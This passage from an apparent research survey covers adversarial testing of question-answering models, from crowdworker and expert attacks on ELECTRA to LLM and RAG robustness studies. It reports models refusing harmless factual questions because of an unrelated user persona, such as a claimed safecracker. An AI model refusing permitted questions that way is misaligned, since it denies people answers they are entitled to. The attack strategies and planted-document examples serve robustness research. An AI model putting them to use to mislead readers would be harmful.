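Each validated error took a median of 81 minutes of work, at an error rate of 1.86%. To speed this up, Bartolo and colleagues gave some writers an assistant. When the writer highlights an answer and presses a button, a BART generator suggests a question. The writer can accept, edit or ignore it. In some settings the assistant also suggests the answer.

The order of the suggestions mattered. The program could start with the questions to which the generator assigned the highest probability, those where ELECTRA's answer differed most from the intended one, or those where ELECTRA's confidence was lowest. The results below are for a generator trained on AdversarialQA.

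| Help for the writer | Validated error rate | Median time per validated error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86% | 81 minutes |
| Questions, most probable first | 3.09% | 41 minutes |
| Questions, largest disagreement with ELECTRA first | 6.30% | 21 minutes |
| Questions and answers, most probable first | 5.63% | 16 minutes |
| Questions and answers, largest disagreement first | 9.46% | 11 minutes |

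Every row uses the same ELECTRA model, so the fivefold rise in its error rate comes entirely from the help that writers received. When the program begins with the largest disagreements, it has already found questions where the model's answer differs from the intended one, and the writer only has to check them. Many of these will be faulty questions rather than model errors, but people are good at telling the two apart and repairing the faulty questions.

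Suggestions from a question generator helped people fool ELECTRA even though it had already trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same kind of generator. Suggestions also helped when workers had no incentive to fool the model. In another setting, workers had no live model to beat and received suggestions from a generator trained only on SQuAD, again with the largest disagreements first. The model's validated error rate on their questions was 4.02%, more than twice the rate for unaided workers who were trying to fool it.

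Finding more errors did not reliably produce better training data. ELECTRA models trained on 2,000 assisted questions scored up to 6.1 F1 points higher on the BERT part of AdversarialQA than those trained on unaided adversarial questions. But the best score on that part came from the most-probable-first order, which had an error rate of only 5.63%. On MRQA, all fifteen assisted settings with a bonus for fooling the model had lower average scores than the unaided one.

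### Expert attackers

Crowdworkers who spend about a minute on each question are fairly weak attackers. In 2022, the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC) invited teams of researchers to write stronger attacks. Under the rules in *The DADC Shared Task* (DADC Workshop, 2022), teams could practise against the model as often as they liked before submitting 100 questions on new passages. The model stayed the same throughout. Teams had to explain every question that fooled it, and successful questions on the same passage had to have different answers. Questions that needed expert knowledge or asked about the passage's structure did not count, and an expert checked the submissions.

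Twelve linguists, computer scientists and other researchers at the University of Texas at Austin reported the highest error rate. In *longhorns at DADC 2022*, Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) report that they fooled the model with 62% of their questions, by their own count before the expert check. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* describes the experience of another team, which fooled the model with 45 of 100 questions, also before verification.

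The model was probably trained on SynQA, although Kovatchev and colleagues do not say so. The competition rules specified the "current best QA model", and a few months earlier the SynQA-trained ELECTRA had led the leaderboard on Dynabench, which hosted the competition. In its paper, the other team also traces the model to 2021 work by Bartolo and colleagues. If it was that ELECTRA, experts fooled it about thirty times as often as unaided crowdworkers had.

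Invalid questions cannot explain most of that difference. Even if the expert had rejected half of the 62 successful questions, 31 errors in 100 would have remained. But the experts had other advantages besides skill. They could skip unpromising passages, and they spent five to ten minutes on each one they used. As many as ten people worked on a question together, and they thought the larger groups did better. They had also run pilot experiments to find out which strategies worked. A determined attacker might have the same advantages, so the rate is relevant to security. But it is a poor measure of how often the model would fail on ordinary questions.

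The pilots showed that the model still relied on matching words and choosing an answer of the expected type. For example, when given a passage about the nineteenth-century colonizer Stephen Austin and asked who won a Golden Globe for Best Actor in 1997, it confidently answered "Stephen Austin".

Many of their successful questions exploited these habits. One passage divides the dust belts around stars into wide belts, with radii of over 50 astronomical units, and narrow belts, with radii of 20 to 30 units and "relatively sharp boundaries". The team asked how one would classify a belt with a radius of 80 to 90 units and relatively sharp boundaries. The size makes it a wide belt, but the model matched the wording about boundaries and answered "narrow belts". The distractor was already in the passage, so the team only had to write a question that pointed to it.

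Dates could fool the model in a similar way. According to another passage, the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The question was where the show was on June 13, 1935. A reader can see that it was still at the Hillsboro, but the model picked the Dixie Tabernacle, apparently because the day and month matched.

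Other questions were hard because of their grammar. In a garden path sentence, the reader starts with one interpretation and has to revise it at the end. The team wrote a question that seems to ask whom the singer Buddy Holly approached about a flight, but its last word shows that it asks who calls that person. The correct answer is Holly, but the model named the person he approached. Questions about the antecedent of a pronoun, part of a list, or a hypothetical product name also led the model to wrong answers.

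Kovatchev and colleagues found the model impressively good on most question types, and only a few strategies fooled it more than half the time. Some of these needed a particular kind of passage, such as one with several dates or many names. The attackers reached a 62% success rate by matching the strategy to the passage, which a fixed set of attack rules would do less well.

At least one of their questions, about which nine composers Aaron Copland was excited to be close to in Paris, also had a doubtful reference answer. The passage lists Ravel, Roussel, Satie and the group known as Les Six, which makes nine. The team's highlighted answer also includes Webern, Berg and Bartók, whom the passage mentions only in the next sentence as having "also impressed him". The model was wrong either way because it named only three composers, but the example shows why the expert check was needed.

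The competition did not measure how much SynQA training helps against such attackers, because no team attacked an otherwise identical model without that training. The 62% is compatible with experts fooling such a model far more often or nearly as often.

### Repeated attack and retraining

SynQA hardened a model once. A longer programme would repeatedly let people attack the hardened model and add their successful questions to the training data. Kaushik and colleagues summarize two early attempts. Dinan and colleagues (2019) found that, over successive rounds, their dialogue safety models became harder for people to fool than models trained on standard data. In 2020, the three-round Adversarial NLI study found that more rounds improved performance on adversarial data. Mixing in ordinary training data improved performance on the original tests as well.

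Adversarial NLI concerns natural language inference, a related task in which a model judges whether a statement follows from a given text. Wallace and colleagues used the same task in their twenty-round study. Running that many rounds on a large variety of texts would have taken years, so they used only ten paragraphs from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. The model only had to classify each statement as definitely following from its paragraph or not.

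They collected data in three ways at the same time, with different workers for each:

- With no model, workers simply wrote statements.
- With a static model, workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same for all twenty rounds.
- With a dynamic model, workers began with the same RoBERTa, but the researchers retrained it after every round on all the statements collected so far.

Each round produced 550 statements per method and took about a day. Workers wrote ten statements about one paragraph and, when facing a model, earned a bonus for each validated error. At least three other people labelled every statement without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept a statement if all three agreed or, after a disagreement, if four out of five did. This left between 6,900 and 7,700 statements per method.

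Over the twenty rounds, workers fooled the static model at a roughly constant rate but fooled the dynamic model less often as training progressed. Retraining therefore made the dynamic model harder to fool, since tired or less inventive workers would have fooled the static model less often too. But the study did not have workers attack a model retrained on ordinary statements about the same ten paragraphs, so the fooling rates alone cannot show that the adversarial statements caused the improvement.

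To test that question separately, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 statements about the same ten paragraphs, without a model in the loop, to cover many kinds of reasoning. Wallace and colleagues removed 21 ambiguous statements and used the rest to compare RoBERTa models trained on each collection. The model with dynamic adversarial training reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies that the standard model was about 79% accurate. The model trained on statements written against the static opponent scored between the two. All three differences were statistically significant.

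Standard data gave the highest accuracy in each of the first four rounds, but the gains soon levelled off, while adversarial data kept improving the model. This may help explain why Kaushik and colleagues got poor results from a single round of adversarial questions. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of varied, difficult examples is hard to learn from, and that the variety helps only when the set is large. Adversarial statements took longer to write and check and cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them the better value in the long run.

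As expected, statements written against the dynamic model were longer, averaging 12.1 words compared with 10.1 for those written without a model, and their grammar became more complex over the rounds. In the last round, a worker without a model wrote "michael faraday's mother was named margaret". A worker facing the dynamic model fooled it with "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which requires counting relatives. Labels in the adversarial collection were also harder to predict without the paragraphs. A model given only the statements predicted 69.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% for the standard collection.

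Training on the dynamic statements also helped ALBERT, another pretrained transformer, but less than it helped RoBERTa. ALBERT reached 83.1% after training on the standard statements and 85.8% after training on the dynamic ones. It made 16% fewer errors, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa, so part of the benefit seems specific to the model that the workers had attacked.

None of the models approached the human accuracy of 93.2%, even with about 700 training statements per paragraph. A real system would rarely have so many examples about the text it is used on. When Wallace and colleagues tested the models on two inference datasets with other texts, all three training methods gave about the same accuracy as the original RoBERTa, before any of the twenty rounds. The adversarial training had improved the model's performance on those ten paragraphs without a measurable benefit on other texts.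 Wallace and colleagues call for similar experiments on question answering and on more passages.

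## Large language models as readers, 2023 to 2026

Most of the models in the earlier experiments learned to read passages by training on SQuAD or similar questions. From about 2023, researchers increasingly tested general language models such as GPT-4 and Llama, which answer questions about a passage on request. These models outscore people on some older adversarial question sets, but added distractors and edited passages still lower their accuracy. Some also refuse easy questions because of something the user has said about himself, which a SQuAD-trained BERT could not do.

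### What changed

A BERT reader marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. A language model writes its answer word by word, so it can combine facts from two sentences or phrase the answer in its own words. It can also be much larger. The biggest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, about 1,200 times as many as the larger BERT model, and was trained on far more text. Developers usually train a pretrained language model further to follow written instructions, and many recent models also learn to work through a problem step by step before answering.

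Any of these changes might replace a special-purpose remedy. Larger size and better pretraining had already raised AddSent scores more than special structures had. A model that has not been fine-tuned on SQuAD is less likely to have learned SQuAD's shortcuts, and one that reasons in steps could compare each part of a question with the passage, as Chen and Durrett's alignment method does by design. But nobody designed these changes as a defence against distractors, so their effect has to be measured.

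Free-form answers also require a different score. If the reference answer is "gravity" and a model writes "Precipitation falls because of gravity", its EM is 0 and its F1 only 0.33, although the answer is right. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, therefore use inclusion match, which counts a response as correct if it contains any of the reference answers. They checked 468 responses by hand and found that the measure was right for 99.8% of the responses it accepted and 95.1% of those it rejected. Inclusion match can wrongly accept a response that mentions both the right answer and a distractor, and its scores are not comparable with the F1 scores of earlier models.

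### AddSent and the problem of contamination

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) tests whether scale solved the brittleness of earlier question answering models. It evaluates pretrained Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on ordinary SQuAD, on Jia and Liang's adversarial version, and on Dynabench SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote to fool a model. The models scored substantially lower on the adversarial sets than on ordinary SQuAD.

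Jia and Liang's set gives a cleaner comparison than Dynabench because it keeps the SQuAD questions and changes only the passage. Dynabench has different questions, which may be harder for people too. The result applies to Llama 3 as of July 2024, not to later Llama models or other companies' models, but it shows that a large increase in size and pretraining was not enough by itself. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh reported near-parity on AddSent in January 2026, but they used an ELECTRA model fine-tuned on AddSent examples, so their finding does not contradict the Llama 3 result.

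Results on old tests are also uncertain because a model's training data may include the test questions and their answers, a problem known as contamination. Language models are trained on text collected from across the web, and SQuAD has been public since 2016, the AddSent examples since 2017 and AdversarialQA since 2020.

Contamination is a particular problem for AddSent because the attack leaves the correct answer unchanged. A model that has memorized the answer "Prague" from its training data can give it without using the passage, and so appear robust to the distractor. A high AddSent score is therefore weak evidence that a language model is robust. Contamination is a less likely explanation for a low score, since memorized answers should have raised it.

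### Passages from Wikipedia's edit history

Wikipedia editors have rewritten many of the paragraphs that SQuAD uses, so its questions can be paired with new passages. Wu and colleagues searched each article's history for two consecutive versions of a SQuAD paragraph, and used the earlier one as the original passage and the later one as the edited passage. They left the questions and answers unchanged, and kept an edited passage only if it still contained all the reference answers to at least one question.

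Wu and colleagues first tried sixteen models fine-tuned on SQuAD, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The edits lowered these models' overall F1 by at most 1.5%. They then collected the questions that such models failed on after an edit into two challenge sets, one with 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and one with 442 from SQuAD 2.0, of which 226 are unanswerable. They tested 22 language models on both sets without further training, and every one did worse on the edited passages. The table shows inclusion match for six of the 22.

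| Model | SQuAD 1.1 set, original | SQuAD 1.1 set, edited | SQuAD 2.0 set, original | SQuAD 2.0 set, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 93.2 | 85.9 | 80.1 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 91.0 | 83.3 | 51.6 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.3 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 | 73.9 | 61.3 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 7B (July 2024) | 90.2 | 82.9 | 51.4 | 49.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 53.4 | 50.0 | 32.8 | 23.5 |

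The largest drop that Wu and colleagues report is a relative decline of 28.3% for Falcon 7B on the SQuAD 2.0 set. The decline is large in relative terms because the model initially answered only a third of the questions correctly and then lost nine percentage points. GPT-4o had net losses of 17 of 234 questions and 22 of 442. Larger models were not always steadier. Falcon 40B lost less than Falcon 7B on the SQuAD 2.0 set but more on the other.

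Whether a fine-tuned model failed seemed to depend on where the passage was edited. Among answerable questions that every fine-tuned model continued to get right, the sentence with the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of cases, compared with 34.5% among those that at least one model began to get wrong. Participants in the 2020 passage-editing study, who were trying to cause errors, had also concentrated on the key sentence. The amount of text changed made no difference, and the type of edit did not predict failure. Copy editing, which is meant to improve the prose, contributed to more than 40% of the errors, while vandalism sometimes led a model to the right answer.

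Three annotators reviewed a sample of 210 of these failures and judged that people could still answer the question in 86% of them. Of the other 29 cases, 26 were unanswerable questions that people might also have got wrong with the original passage, so the edit itself was rarely the cause of the difficulty.

But the challenge sets contain only questions that had already caused other models to fail, so the drops overstate the effect of a typical edit. On four other datasets, where Wu and colleagues did not select for failures, the effects were mostly smaller. No model lost more than 2.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions need several steps, and a few models improved on DROP and TyDi QA. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the worst result on unselected questions, losing 10% on DROP.

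Contamination could distort these drops in either direction. A model that has memorized the original paragraph loses part of that advantage when the wording changes, which would exaggerate the drop. If it has memorized only the answer, it can do well on both versions, which would hide a weakness. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave its extent to future work.

A preprint of the study, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, also applied the method to AdversarialQA. The accuracy of thirteen open language models with at most 14 billion parameters fell by an average of 11.0% on the questions written against BiDAF, 12.7% on those written against BERT and 11.1% on those written against RoBERTa. These drops deserve some caution because the 2026 version leaves out AdversarialQA and its results on DROP are very different from the preprint's. Falcon3 7B, for example, lost 31.7%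 on DROP in the preprint but gained 2.0% in the 2026 version.

### Training and prompting with edited passages

Wu and colleagues collected about 5,300 edited passages from SQuAD's training articles and retrained six of the fine-tuned models with them. On the SQuAD 2.0 challenge set, all six became more accurate on edited passages. On the SQuAD 1.1 set, four improved and two got worse. DeBERTa's F1 on the edited passages rose from 78.5 to 81.5, while RoBERTa's fell from 79.5 to 76.5. The models usually lost some accuracy on the original passages.

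They also trained models on artificial changes, made by thirteen programs that altered characters or words. This training helped with real edits, sometimes more than training on real edits did. This is modest evidence that training on one kind of change can protect against another.

Wu and colleagues put two examples in the prompt rather than retraining any of the large language models. Each example had a question, its original passage and an edited passage. They count a smaller relative drop in accuracy from original to edited passages as greater robustness, which can mislead when a model gets worse on both. OLMo's drop on the SQuAD 1.1 set shrank from 8.1% to 0.6% because its accuracy fell more on the original passages (from 90.2 to 76.5) than on the edited ones (from 82.9 to 76.1).

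Accuracy on the edited passages is a better guide, and by that measure the examples helped only two of twelve models on the SQuAD 1.1 set and four of twelve on the SQuAD 2.0 set. Mistral 7B was one of the few clear successes. Its accuracy on the SQuAD 1.1 set rose from 73.1 to 77.8, while its accuracy on the original passages fell by less than one point.

### Measuring whether a test is still adversarial

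Tests with edited passages reuse questions that people wrote years ago for another purpose. Researchers can also check whether questions written to fool a model still do so. Low scores alone aren't enough evidence, because a question may be so obscure or badly worded that people fail it too. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) therefore propose AdvScore, which compares models with people on the same questions.

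AdvScore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Here the test takers are both people and models. If β_i is the skill of test taker i and θ_j the difficulty of question j, the probability of a right answer is

p_ij = σ(γ_j(β_i − θ_j)),

where σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. When skill equals difficulty, the probability is one half. The discrimination γ_j determines how sharply the probability changes as skill moves away from that point. An ambiguous question such as "What is a capital of Georgia?" has a γ near zero, because skill hardly affects whether someone says Atlanta or Tbilisi.

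The score of a question combines three quantities:

- **The margin μ_j** is the probability of a right answer for a skilled person minus that for a skilled model. "Skilled" means above the average of one's own group, and the calculation uses the mean skill of everyone who qualifies.
- **The disagreement δ_j** is the average deviation among the right-answer probabilities of the best people, those at least one standard deviation above the human mean. Sung and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of ambiguity.
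- **The discriminability κ_j** measures how well the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. They define it as 1 − exp(−T_j), where T_j is the area under the curve γ_j²p(1 − p) over all levels of skill. Since the slope of p is γ_j p(1 − p), and p rises from 0 to 1, this area is simply γ_j.

The formula is

AdvScore_j = μ_j / (1 + δ_j) × (1 + κ_j),

and the score of a dataset is the average over its questions. Suppose a question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, and that the skilled human and the skilled model have skills of 0.5 and −0.5. Their chances of answering correctly are 0.73 and 0.27, so μ is 0.46, and κ is 1 − e⁻² = 0.86. With a disagreement of 0.1, the score is 0.46/1.1 × 1.86 = 0.78. If the model had the higher skill and the person the lower, the margin would be negative and so would the score.

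AdvScore is more suitable for comparing datasets than for judging single questions. Each test taker has one skill value for a whole dataset, so the group that is more skilled overall has the higher probability of a correct answer on every question. AdvScore therefore cannot represent a question on which the weaker group does better. In one dataset, 45% of people and only 17% of models knew the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered, yet the question's AdvScore is −0.37. The score is negative because the models are more skilled on the dataset as a whole, so we can learn little about this question from it. Sung and colleagues, however, regard such cases as proof that raw success rates mislead.

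### Which old sets stopped being adversarial

Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to their own new dataset, AdvQA, and to three older ones. TrickMe contains questions that Quizbowl writers wrote in 2018 to fool models. FM2 contains statements to judge true or false, and Bamboogle has two-step questions, such as one about the capital of the second-largest US state. They tested ten models, ranging from a 2020 retrieval system to GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Command R+.

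| Dataset | Average margin | AdvScore with models up to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | −0.21 |

They also recalculated the scores for each year from 2020, using the models that had appeared by that year. TrickMe was the most adversarial set in 2020 but lost much of its score over the next four years. AdvQA's score declined least. FM2 and Bamboogle have scored below zero since 2022, meaning skilled models did better on them than skilled people.

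However, the rankings depend on who answered the questions. AdvQA's human answers came partly from eight teams of trivia experts, while Bamboogle's came from crowdworkers, one of whom responded "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. Experts would probably have raised Bamboogle's score. The amount of data is also unclear, because the abstract reports 9,347 human responses but the main text reports 1,839 for AdvQA and 10,391 for Bamboogle alone.

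Contamination may account for some of the decline in the older sets. They had been online longer, so models had more chances to learn from them, whereas AdvQA's questions date from 2023. Sung and colleagues say FM2's fall could reflect either better fact-checking or similar questions in the training data. In either case, a set that no longer fools models is no longer useful as an adversarial test, but only better fact-checking would mean the models had improved.

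### New questions from trivia experts

Five experienced trivia writers produced 399 questions for AdvQA. As they typed, an interface showed several systems' answers and highlighted the words that most affected those answers, much as the 2018 Quizbowl interface had done. An editor and the players in eight tournaments then removed unfair questions, which left 182.

AdvQA's writers tested their questions live against retrieval systems and two small transformers, DistilBERT and T5, so the dataset doesn't show how often people can fool GPT-4 when they see its answers. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) argues that large models are harder to stump because they know more and because it is harder to see how they reach an answer. Still, writing against the weaker systems produced questions on which skilled people outperformed the skilled models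 of 2024.

An average margin of 0.17 means that skilled people had an estimated chance of answering correctly 17 percentage points higher than skilled models did. Sung and colleagues do not report each model's accuracy, but they give examples. One question asks for the president of the country that the second letter in "BRICS" stands for. People answered "Putin", while GPT-4 stopped one step early and answered "Russia". Another asks what play you get if you "take away four from a group including Barnard and Smith". The group is the Seven Sisters, a set of American colleges, so the answer is *Three Sisters*.

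Some of the questions were hard for people too, or not entirely fair. Only a third of the human answers to one literary puzzle were right, and no model solved it. Another question asks for the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*, but the sky has several colours.

The researchers conclude that models were weakest on common sense and on questions about everyday life, but only 8 of the 182 questions test common sense and only 11 are about lifestyle. AdvQA gives the model no passage, so it cannot replace a reading test, and a wrong answer can come from missing knowledge as well as bad reasoning. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

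### Answers that change with the person asking

A user's description of himself is another kind of irrelevant text. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, placed such descriptions in front of factual questions from five datasets. Some personas matched the topic, while others, such as an aspiring shipbroker asking about medicine, did not. The correct answer was the same for everyone. Two of the datasets are PubMedQA, with yes-no-maybe questions about biomedical research, and TriviaQA. These are the accuracies of six models without a persona and with an unrelated one:

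| Model | PubMedQA, no persona | PubMedQA, unrelated persona | TriviaQA, no persona | TriviaQA, unrelated persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2 | 18.1 | 87.6 | 60.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0 | 36.0 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2 | 44.1 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0 | 39.9 | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 45.1 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 41.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

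This is oversensitivity, because the answers changed even though the question had not. Claude Sonnet 3 lost more than half its accuracy on PubMedQA. The effect was much weaker in Claude Sonnet 3.5, and on TriviaQA it almost disappeared in every model except the oldest Claude. A persona that matched the topic could raise accuracy, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 on PubMedQA (from 45.1 to 47.8), which also suggests that the models gave weight to irrelevant information.

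Akpinar and colleagues then analysed 2,000 cases in which an unrelated persona changed whether the answer was right. In 868, a model replied that it did not know the answer to a question it had answered without the persona. In 206, a model refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the person asking. When a user introduced himself as a safecracker, one model refused to name the country whose parliament is called the Vouli, saying that it could not help with illegal activities. Another model adopted the user's persona. When an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge, it replied that its own knowledge was focused on dentistry.

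Here the models often gave no answer, much as models trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstained too readily under attack. Instruction training may have had a similar side effect by teaching models when to refuse, but the study did not test this.

Akpinar and colleagues tried one remedy, a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that precedes the user's text. It told the model to be an objective assistant that answers questions accurately and concisely. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the prompt reduced the relative change in accuracy caused by unrelated personas from 89% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 3 and from 22% to 0.3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The scores in the table already include the prompt, so the losses shown there remained despite it. The researchers did not test retraining.

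Personas mattered less when the model had evidence to read. TabFact is the closest of the five datasets to reading comprehension, because the model receives a table and judges whether a statement about it is true. No model lost more than 3.3 points on TabFact with an unrelated persona. The table may have kept the models focused on the question, though the task format could also explain the small losses.

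The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the persona. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (October 2026) tested twenty models with and without a request to reason step by step. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, the request lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 92.6% to 80.2% but raised GPT-4.1-mini's from 89.0% to 96.2%. GPT-4o's accuracy changed little, from 96.6% to 95.6%. Adding a fixed role to the request raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only to 84.8%. A prompt that helps one model can therefore harm a closely related one, so an accuracy figure applies to a model and its prompt together.

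### Reasoning as a possible remedy

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tested whether models trained to reason at length, rather than only prompted for intermediate steps, keep a right answer when a user repeatedly challenges it. Eight of nine were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o. Among them, GPT-5.1 averaged 98.9% accuracy over the rounds of challenge and GPT-5.2 averaged 96.3%, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o.

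The study's hypothesis is that writing out the steps helps a model stick to its answer. But the reasoning models are also newer than GPT-4o and differ from it in their other training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the steps. The significant differences were also fairly small, between 0.12 and 0.40 standard deviations. Misleading passages also pose a different problem from a user's objections. A model that sticks to its answers will resist objections, but if a passage has already misled it, it may stick to a wrong answer.

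For images, however, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning models generally referred to distractors more often than base models from the same families, especially in wrong answers. A model that takes an irrelevant detail as evidence can thus go on to reason from it.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested reasoning models on NoisyBench, a benchmark that adds irrelevant text to existing tasks. With random documents in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported average fell from 77.8 to 70.8. Most of that loss came from tasks that do not involve reading documents. Accuracy dropped from 84.4 to 72.0 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 52.0 to 40.0 on one tool-use task.

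On the three tasks in which the model answers from retrieved documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 0.5, 2.3 and 3.0 points, so it evidently ignored most of the added text. Random documents are a mild test, however, because a text on another subject seldom resembles the question, whereas an AddSent distractor repeats nearly all of it.

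## Hardening models that read retrieved documents, 2023 to 2026

A SQuAD model receives the passage that contains the answer. Outside such tests, people usually ask a question without supplying a passage, so the system has to find one. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a retriever to search a collection, such as Wikipedia or the web, for the documents that best match the question. A language model then reads the top few documents along with the question and writes an answer.

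Retrieval brings back the distractor problem even without an attacker, because retrievers look for text that resembles the question, and a wrong document often resembles it too, much like an AddSent sentence. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, give the example of a question about an American television series, "Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?" A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters correctly answers Steve Burton from memory, but gets the answer wrong after reading a retrieved text about the actor Jason Gerhardt, who played a character called Cooper Barrett.

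Some retrieved documents are outdated or false, and an attacker may have planted some of these. The model's stored knowledge can also conflict with a document, and either one may be right. The model therefore has to determine whether to use the documents at all, unlike BiDAF, which always extracted its answer from the passage it was given.

### Training on useful and useless documents

Yoran and colleagues consider a model robust if relevant documents improve its answers and irrelevant ones do not make them worse. Llama 2 failed the second condition. On Natural Questions, it scored 29.6 EM without documents. When the worked examples in its prompt each included a good document, it scored 39.0 with the top Google result and 17.2 with a random document. When the examples had no documents, it scored 41.0 and 28.2, respectively. The good documents in the examples had apparently led it to rely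 on any document it received.

The first approach was a filter in which a small natural language inference model checks whether the document supports the answer. If it does not, the system uses an answer written without documents. On 2WikiMQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, the filter raised F1 with random documents from 13.7 to 32.0, the same score as without retrieval. But it rejected many useful documents, and F1 with the top Google result fell from 51.6 to 38.3.

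Training worked better. For each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, Yoran and colleagues chose one of three documents with equal probability: the top search result, a low-ranked result, or the top result for a different question. They then trained Llama 2 to answer correctly in all three cases. When the document is about something else, the model can answer only from stored knowledge. To avoid training it to make answers up, they left out questions that GPT-3 could not answer.

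GPT-3 split each multi-step question into simpler ones, and the retriever supplied a document at every step. About 400 to 500 questions per dataset were enough. The table compares this mixture with training on no documents and with training on only the top results. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions with unstated steps.

| Training documents | Natural Questions, top result | Natural Questions, random | 2WikiMQA, top result | 2WikiMQA, random | StrategyQA, top result | StrategyQA, random |
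|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.1 | 64.6 | 40.4 | 67.1 | 66.6 |
| Top result only | 46.3 | 31.4 | 66.7 | 37.5 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mixture | 45.7 | 33.8 | 66.9 | 41.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Training on the mixture instead of only top results added 2.4 to 4.1 points when the test document was random. When the test document was the top result, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 to a gain of 1.1, about as large as the variation between runs. Given random documents, the model did about as well as one trained and tested without any documents (34.1, 42.2 and 69.8), so it had learned to ignore useless text with almost no loss of accuracy.

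However, random documents are easy to recognize. With low-ranked results, which are closer to the question, the mixture scored between 0.3 points lower and 1.1 points higher than training on top results only. Yoran and colleagues also checked cases on Natural Questions where adding a document changed the untrained model's answer from right to wrong. The wrong answer came from the document in 77% of these cases for low-ranked results and 37% for random documents.

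### Newer models and harder documents

Later studies reach different conclusions about how much special training newer models need. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an older and a newer Llama model in several ways and tested them on four question answering datasets with five retrieved documents per question. Two of the methods add a penalty to the ordinary loss, one for the gap between the model's results with the best and worst documents and the other for the variance across different kinds of documents.

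| Training method (average EM) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Top retrieved document | 41.66 | 49.15 |
| Random choice among retrieved documents | 41.07 | 48.30 |
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | 40.74 | 47.82 |
| Document for a different question | 39.82 | 45.87 |
| Penalty on the best-to-worst gap | 40.64 | 44.31 |
| Penalty on variance | 46.72 | 46.86 |

With the variance penalty, Llama 2 scored five points higher than with any other method in the table, but Llama 3 scored 2.3 points lower than with plain training on the top document. Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Qwen model family and concluded that complex training helps less as models improve.

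These tests used ordinary search results, so they measure the mixture's effect in normal use, where it scored 0.9 points lower than training on the top document for Llama 2 and 1.3 points lower for Llama 3. They do not show that newer models can do without training against misleading or planted documents. Liu, Lin and Liu (2026) are less optimistic in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, arguing that the structure of attention often prevents standard fine-tuning from teaching a model to use relevant text while ignoring the rest. They report significant gains from a different fine-tuning method.

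*The Distracting Effect* (2025) makes the training documents harder by searching, for each of 800 questions, for the passages most likely to mislead a model. In its hardest training set, half of the examples combine one relevant passage with the four most distracting ones, and the other half contain five distracting passages and no relevant one. A model therefore cannot learn to assume that one of the five must be relevant, an assumption much like the one models learned from SQuAD 1.1. The test passages were chosen by the same methods as the training passages, so the evaluation is closer to a test on the attack used in training than on a new one.

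Retrieved documents can also be relevant but wrong. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) found that documents with factual errors affected performance more than irrelevant ones. The paper trains a model to summarize retrieved documents before another model answers the question. It inserts errors into some useful documents and trains the summarizer to rely on the correct ones.

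*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) used a program to create false documents by replacing correct names with plausible wrong ones. Llama 3.3 70B became less accurate as the number of false documents rose from one to three. The paper's own defence, MADAM-RAG, was the most accurate method at each level, but its accuracy also fell.

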